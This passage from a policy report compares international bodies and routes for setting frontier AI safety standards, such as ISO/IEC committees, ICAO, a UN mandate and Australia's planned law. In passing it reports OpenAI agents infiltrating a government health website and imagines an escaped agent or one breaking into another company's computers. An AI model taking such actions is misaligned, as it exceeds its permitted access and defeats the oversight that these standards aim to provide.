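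*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta.

The signatories made several commitments:

- Governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by "common technical standards".
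- They will publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository.
- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and will have a way to shut models down, including during training and internal use.
- Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.
- They will share information on serious incidents and explore whether they need a new mechanism for cooperation.

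The declaration does not specify who should write the technical standards. It gives a supporting role to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which AI safety institutes work together on testing. The institutes could develop testing methods and later take them to SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, but the signatories did not commit to this.

Qualifications also weaken some of the promises. The signatories promised strict compliance only with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. A developer in a country without such standards would have little to comply with. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", in line with existing arrangements, so a company could argue that it already does enough.

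CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, agreed with the declaration's contents but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical cooperation but stressed that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

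The public repository is the easiest commitment for outsiders to check, because they can see whether signatories publish comparable results. It could also help countries that can't afford to test every model themselves.

Britain plans to raise the subject of international AI standards again when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The United States and China are members, so Britain could put the proposals to both governments there.

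### China's proposal and the talks with the United States

China has supported a larger UN role than the United States will accept, but in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The Chinese government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters and presented the organisation as a way to share AI with developing countries and to prevent a few countries and companies from controlling the technology.

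In October 2026 China published the "Xiong'an Vision", which advocates UN-centred AI regulation and more open-source cooperation with developing countries (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). Open models appeal to countries that can't afford to train their own, but they make some safety standards harder to apply because users can remove the safeguards. The Paris signatories acknowledged this problem and said they wanted to address it without losing the benefits of open models.

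Senior US and Chinese officials met on 20 September and pledged further discussions on AI safety. After Presidents Trump and Xi met a few days later, the US government announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents.

This dialogue includes the two countries that signed neither the Call nor the Paris declaration. They could use it to warn each other about an escaped AI agent without first agreeing on a global definition of an incident. They might also find it easier to discuss sensitive tests in private than in front of every UN member. But other countries are not included, and a private agreement would give them no evidence that either government was keeping its promises. If the two did agree on a threshold, an international body could use it as a starting point, although other governments might object to a rule they did not help write.

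### Australia's plan for mandatory standards

On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would legislate without waiting for an international agreement. It published its plan on the same day as the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI agents had infiltrated a government health website.

The "Australian AI Standards" would be legal requirements, not technical standards in the sense ISO and the IEC use. They would apply to any frontier AI company that wanted to operate in Australia. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to:

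- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise.

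The government had not published draft legislation or a start date. It still had to decide which companies the law would cover, what evaluators would be allowed to see, what would count as an incident and how quickly companies would have to report one. International technical standards could supply some of these details.

Australia also has to decide how to treat companies that report their own failures. A parliamentary committee recommended limiting the government's use of voluntarily disclosed information in enforcement. Companies would then have less reason to hide a near miss, but a careless company might escape some of the consequences. The November announcement did not mention these protections, although the government accepted a separate recommendation to explore them.

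Australia's law could make the Call's request for mandatory testing enforceable, at least in Australia. A developer would have to accept the conditions or give up Australian customers, and it would lose much more business by refusing if several of the Call's signatories imposed the same conditions.

### The case for a UN mandate

Supporters of a UN role argue that every country faces the risks, so every country should help write the rules. Guterres makes this case most consistently and describes the Global Dialogue as the place where every country has a voice. Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the November summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports.

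Mills cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the Global South, were not represented in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. An agreement among a few wealthy countries could still produce good tests, but governments left out of it would have less reason to trust or use them.

A wide membership could also improve safety directly. A model can cause harm in countries that had no part in developing it, and those countries may notice failures that the developer missed. If they belonged to a shared reporting system, they could warn others. They would also have a stronger claim to receive help with testing, which many of them can't afford.

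### The case against

The most consequential opposition comes from the US government. In September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre (2026) in *Statement*. A treaty without the United States would not bind the country where many of the leading developers are based. ICAO operated without the Soviet Union until 1970, but the United States, then the leading aviation power, was a member from the beginning.

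Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, is more concerned about delay. He welcomed the calls for coordination but argued that every country should immediately license developers, make them liable for harm and exclude those that fail basic safety requirements. This is mainly an argument against waiting for a UN institution before regulating, since national laws do not rule one out and could later give its standards legal force.

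Expertise is another weakness, as Fort's low rating for a globally inclusive group suggested. Guterres' invitation to developers and safety institutes to work with the scientific panel is partly a way around this problem, but it may make the panel depend on the companies whose models it assesses. Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, said that practical work must support international cooperation and pointed to her country's safety institute, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*.

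A UN institution could leave most of the technical work to such institutes and concentrate on approving common methods and sharing results. It would then need fewer specialists of its own, and could be useful before the United States or China joined. Verification would be much harder without those two countries, because inspectors would have no agreed right to enter many of the most important laboratories and data centres.

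## What the bodies have in common, where they differ, and what each could lend to frontier AI

The table compares the older bodies on the points that a new forum for frontier AI would also have to settle.

| | ISO/IEC JTC 1 | CEN and CENELEC | Common Criteria group | ICAO | IAEA safety standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who convened it | ISO and the IEC | National standards bodies and electrical engineers | Five governments | Governments, by treaty | Governments, by treaty |
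| Who votes | National bodies | National bodies | Member governments | 36 elected states; all members can object | An expert commission, then the Board of Governors for requirements |
| Decision rule | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against | A majority of members voting and a larger majority of the weighted vote | Members ratify the arrangement; ISO/IEC rules govern the standard itself | Two-thirds of the Council, unless a majority of members disapproves | Endorsement, then approval |
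| Usual time to a standard | Up to 36 months; about a year for a finished text | Six years on average for a harmonised standard | No set period | About two years | The Statute sets none |
| Source of legal force | Laws and contracts that cite the standard | Citation by the European Commission | Government purchasing rules | A treaty duty to comply or report a difference | National law, or an agreement to receive IAEA help |
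| Who checks compliance | Outside certifiers, if anyone | The manufacturer or a notified body, then inspectors | Accredited laboratories under government review | National regulators, which ICAO audits | National regulators |

The times are only roughly comparable because the European figure runs until the standard has legal effect, while ICAO's stops when the Council adopts the text.

### Patterns in the table

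A treaty does not guarantee that a standard will have much force. Private associations founded CEN, yet its harmonised standards carry more legal weight in the EU than the treaty-based IAEA's safety standards do in most countries. A standard's force depends more on whether someone controls access to something the regulated company or country needs, such as a market, a contract or permission to land. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that similarly found treaties have worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and included a way to enforce them.

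Robert Trager and others have proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries against international standards. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. This would combine ICAO's audits of governments with a penalty like the one the United States imposes on airlines from countries with weak oversight. Other countries would have a strong reason to join if the United States and China both did. Without either of them, the members would mostly be cutting themselves off from the best models.

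The organisations that give the most countries a vote also leave them the most freedom to ignore the result. JTC 1's members can disregard its standards, while CEN's members cannot, but most of CEN's members belong to the European Union and so share laws and courts. ICAO's rule is between the two and would be the easiest for a frontier AI forum to borrow. Under it, members would follow a standard by default, and a government that departed from it would have to tell the others how.

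Arrangements for checking compliance would be harder to copy. Common Criteria members accept one another's shallower evaluations but make no general promise to accept the deepest ones, which are the kind governments would most need to share for frontier AI, such as tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. Researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues suggest that private auditors run routine benchmarks, which require only ordinary user access, and that public institutes with security clearances handle the most serious risks, where testers may need to examine or modify the model itself. An institute might get that deeper access only to models developed in its own country, in which case every other government would have to trust its report.

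The IAEA's practice of making assistance conditional on following its standards could also help. The same review mentions regional safety institutes for countries that cannot afford their own. Such an institute could test models for a government on condition that the government used the common methods and reported incidents in the common format.

### How far AI could move during one project

METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Two 2026 publications, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, report that time horizons double about every four months, though the institute's figure is based on an 80% success rate.

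At that rate, a 36-month ISO/IEC project spans nine doublings, a factor of 512, and a 12-month route spans three, a factor of 8. If the best model could manage one-hour tasks at the start, the best model 12 months later could manage a task that takes a full working day, and the best model after 36 months could manage one that takes about three months of full-time work.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

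| Doubling time | Growth over 12 months | Growth over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 times | 4,096 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 512 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 64 times |

These figures are more a warning about the timetable than a forecast. METR's tasks mostly involve software. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody could yet confirm a 512-fold increase from one hour. The trend could also slow or speed up within three years. A longer time horizon doesn't make a model proportionally more dangerous, because danger also depends on the model's knowledge, its safeguards and who is using it.

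Faster drafting would help only up to a point. ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026) reports that ISO and the IEC issued new guidance in June on how their committees may use AI tools. But the default comment and voting periods in a full project add up to 38 weeks. Even if a committee could draft instantly, those 38 weeks would allow more than two doublings, a factor of about 4.5.

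### A stable standard with replaceable tests

A committee could put duties that go out of date slowly in the main text and leave the tests to annexes that a smaller expert group revises. The main text might cover record-keeping and the authority to stop a release, while an annex might contain the current test of hacking skill. The Common Criteria already separate their general method from their protection profiles.

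Under ISO/IEC rules, the committee can update the tests by amending the annex, which doesn't reopen the rest of the standard to comments. An amendment still goes through the usual drafting and voting, and a third amendment requires a new edition. The committee can also leave updates to a maintenance agency if the technical management board specifically authorises the agency to change the text.

The third way, publishing the standard as a database, looks the most promising. Anyone entitled to propose a new standard can request a change to an entry. A manager normally prepares the request within four weeks, and experts then have eight weeks by default to comment, or as few as four. The expert team must represent at least five of the committee's P-members. National bodies then vote. Preparation and comments would take about 12 weeks, so a replacement test might be ready in four to six months.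 Creating the database would still require the ordinary stages and the technical management board's approval.

Suppose the annex contains 50 hacking tasks, and the main text requires extra safeguards for any model that completes 60% of them. When models start to complete nearly all the tasks, the experts replace them with harder ones. A model now needs much greater ability to reach 60%, so the experts have loosened the safety rule without changing its text. The committee could avoid this by defining the threshold as a specific ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without expert help. The expert group would then decide what score on each new test corresponds to that ability, and run the old and new versions on the same models for a while to keep results comparable.

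Publishing the tasks would let developers train their models on them, deliberately or by accident. The annex could specify how to build and score a test while safety institutes kept the tasks secret. Other countries would then have to trust the institutes, and trust of this kind was difficult to establish in the dispute over the NSA's ciphers. Several institutes could reduce that difficulty by each writing a separate set of tasks to the same specification.

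A law that cites a specific edition, as the British plug regulations did, would be out of date once the annex was revised. If the law instead refers to whatever edition is current, a few experts can change companies' legal duties. Under a compromise modelled on ICAO's procedure, a new annex would take effect after a fixed period unless a majority of member governments objected. Governments would keep control without having to approve every test.

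The remedy therefore works reasonably well for tests that stop being useful. It doesn't settle how much danger is acceptable, and a small group that included many employees of developers would be a poor choice to decide that. Disputes over wording are easier to handle. A testing laboratory can ask the ISO/IEC committee for a clarification. The responsible group has four weeks to respond once it accepts the request, but the clarification cannot add or change a requirement.

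### Three possible memberships

Fort compares three groups that could write standards with the help of AI safety institutes, judging each on responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise. Responsiveness means keeping up with AI and revising standards as the technology changes. Legitimacy requires broad participation, endorsement by the relevant countries and protection against capture by industry. Expertise means having enough technical knowledge to write standards that assessors can apply.

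| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds, tests and company processes |
| The United States and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| Globally inclusive, as in SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Vocabulary and standards that let systems work together |

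These groups could work side by side. For example, the Seoul signatories could write a test method and later submit it to SC 42. Fort expected China to be reluctant to join a forum made up mainly of countries aligned with the United States, and suggested that China and the United States might work with each other alone to keep the work fast. That would leave out other countries and most of the companies and civil society groups with an interest in the result.

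Much has changed since Fort's paper. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with a safety institute or something similar in October 2024. The British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers, and the American one had about a dozen staff and $10 million for the year. By September 2026, Kenya and India also had institutes, although neither had signed the Seoul Declaration. Australia plans for its institute to provide expertise to a regulator that can impose penalties. Araujo and colleagues noted concerns that close relations with industry might affect the institutes' impartiality, and those concerns become more serious when an institute's advice has legal consequences.

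The Seoul group also looks less united. Fort expected it to move quickly because its members were reasonably aligned, but in autumn 2026 they supported different initiatives. Australia, Germany and Singapore were among the first to sign the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, while France, Japan and the United Kingdom later signed the Paris declaration. Canada signed both, and the United States signed neither. A high rating for responsiveness now seems optimistic for any standard that requires all the members to agree.

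The prospects for the United States and China have improved in one respect, because their new channel for communicating about AI incidents is close to the kind of cooperation Fort thought would suit them. But they have announced no common standard, and they don't need one for the channel to work.

SC 42 now has 49 participating members, up from 39 at the time of Fort's paper. Fort rated its expertise low because its members are mostly general standards organisations that rely on specialists in their own countries. OpenAI's participation adds expertise, but it also strengthens the case for involving safety institutes, which Fort saw as a counterweight to industry. SC 42's low rating for speed still seems fair.

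### From a US specification to a European standard

A standard for reporting AI incidents would define what counts as a serious incident, set severity levels and list what a report must contain. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers during a test, for instance, officials in any country could understand the resulting report.

In the table, the ISO/IEC rules fix the voting periods and thresholds, but the times are otherwise rough estimates.

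| Step | Who could block it | Likely time | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and outside experts write a US specification | A leading developer that refuses to take part | 6–12 months | The OASIS format for security advisories |
| INCITS turns it into a national standard | The INCITS executive board | 12–18 months | The INCITS frontier AI project, opened in June 2026 |
| ISO and the IEC adopt it | 17 of SC 42's 49 P-members in the first ballot, or 13 in the second if only P-members vote | 6–9 months | Office Open XML |
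| CEN and CENELEC adopt it | Their national members | About a year | ISO/IEC 42001, circulated for European adoption |
| The European Commission requests and cites a standard on the subject | The Commission | 1–3½ more years | EN 18286 |

The first four steps would take between three and just over four years. A test of hacking skill could be outdated by then, but a definition of an incident should stay useful for longer.

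National standards at INCITS go through a series of milestones, including approval of the project proposal, public review and a decision by the executive board. The Americans could also involve other countries before they finish a national standard. An older note from T10, a US committee on computer storage, lists four ways to work with JTC 1: develop the standard there from the start, contribute a design, contribute a document for the full process, or submit a finished national standard to the fast track. The fast track gives other countries the least influence over the text.

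OASIS, a standards consortium, wanted JTC 1 to approve its format for security advisories. The formal ballot would go to the whole of JTC 1 rather than to the security experts in SC 27, so OASIS planned to show those experts a draft beforehand. It would consider minor corrections but refuse substantive technical changes, because it had already approved the format.

The procedure that replaces the fast track gives the specialist committee more control, because its P-members vote first on whether to begin. The new rules took effect on 5 October 2026, according to *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026). The two ballots take at least 16 weeks, so no document could have completed both under those rules by early December.

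An existing standard could also obstruct a fast-track proposal. Under the old procedure, a national body could claim that a fast-track text contradicted another standard, and the five-month ballot could not begin until the organisations had resolved the matter, according to the *Overview of Fast Track Process from Subcommittee Perspective*. The new procedure requires the proposer to confirm that there is no conflict. SC 42 has its own project on incident reporting. If SC 42 published first, the proposer of an American text that used different definitions might have to revise or withdraw it.

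Governments that want the document sooner could ask SC 42 to adopt it as a temporary Publicly Available Specification. The chair can start the adoption ballot without first holding a vote on whether to begin, so countries could have a common form much sooner.

Countries would probably disagree about reporting deadlines, and some may not accept those in the EU's Code of Practice. ISO/IEC rules let a standard include options for differences in national law if the options are few and well justified. The standard could therefore fix the contents of a report and let each country set its own deadline. It could also have a registration authority, a single organisation that assigns identifiers, number each incident so that governments know when they are discussing the same one.

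The last step is the most doubtful. The Commission would need to make a new request, because its current one excludes general-purpose models. The Commission might also find that the American definition neglected harm to fundamental rights. Companies could still use the form to file their reports under the Code if the AI Office accepted it.

### From a UN mandate to national law

The same standard could start with the United Nations. These times are also estimates, based on how long similar steps have taken.

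| Step | Who could block it | Likely time | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The General Assembly asks for a standard | Half of the countries voting, or just over a third if it needs money from the UN budget | About a year | The UN's scientific panel on AI |
| An expert panel writes it | No one formally, but developers and their governments could withhold information | 1–2 years | ICAO's expert groups |
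| Countries vote on the text | A single country at the ITU; in treaty talks, any country can refuse to join | A few months to eight years | The nuclear treaties of 1986 and 1994 |
| Countries write it into national law | Each country's legislature | 1–3½ years | The EU's AI Act |

In total, this route could take from about three and a half years to more than 14. Countries committed to creating a scientific panel in the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, as Scholefield and colleagues note, and did so the following year. But the panel only assesses research, so the General Assembly would need to assign the drafting to another group. Guterres's one-year deadline for a framework would leave that group very little time.

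The vote is the hardest step to predict. After Chernobyl, governments agreed on a treaty on early notice of accidents within the year, but took eight years to agree on one on reactor safety. AI incident reporting is closer to the early-notice treaty, since governments would share information without having to accept rules on how to run an industry. But the 1986 negotiators had just seen what could happen without such a system, which may have helped them agree quickly.

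A framework convention might shorten the wait. Countries would first agree on general duties and leave the details to later protocols, as they did on climate change. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, recommend listing the likely protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating them. Incident reporting could come first, while countries still argued about safety thresholds. Other researchers in the review doubt that governments can create any new AI agreement or institution soon, because the major powers are rivals and negotiation and ratification are slow. They would strengthen the existing organisations instead.

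If the United States refused to join, other countries could still pass laws requiring American developers to report incidents as a condition of doing business there, as Australia plans to do. These laws would work less well for a model that a developer used only inside the United States, because a foreign regulator might not learn of an incident. ICAO's audits also suggest that some countries would pass the law but fail to hire people who could investigate the reports.

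If SC 42 had already agreed on a definition and a form, the UN's experts could use those and concentrate on who must report, to whom and how quickly. That would be especially useful after a serious AI accident, when governments might be willing to sign an agreement within months and would have little time to draft one.
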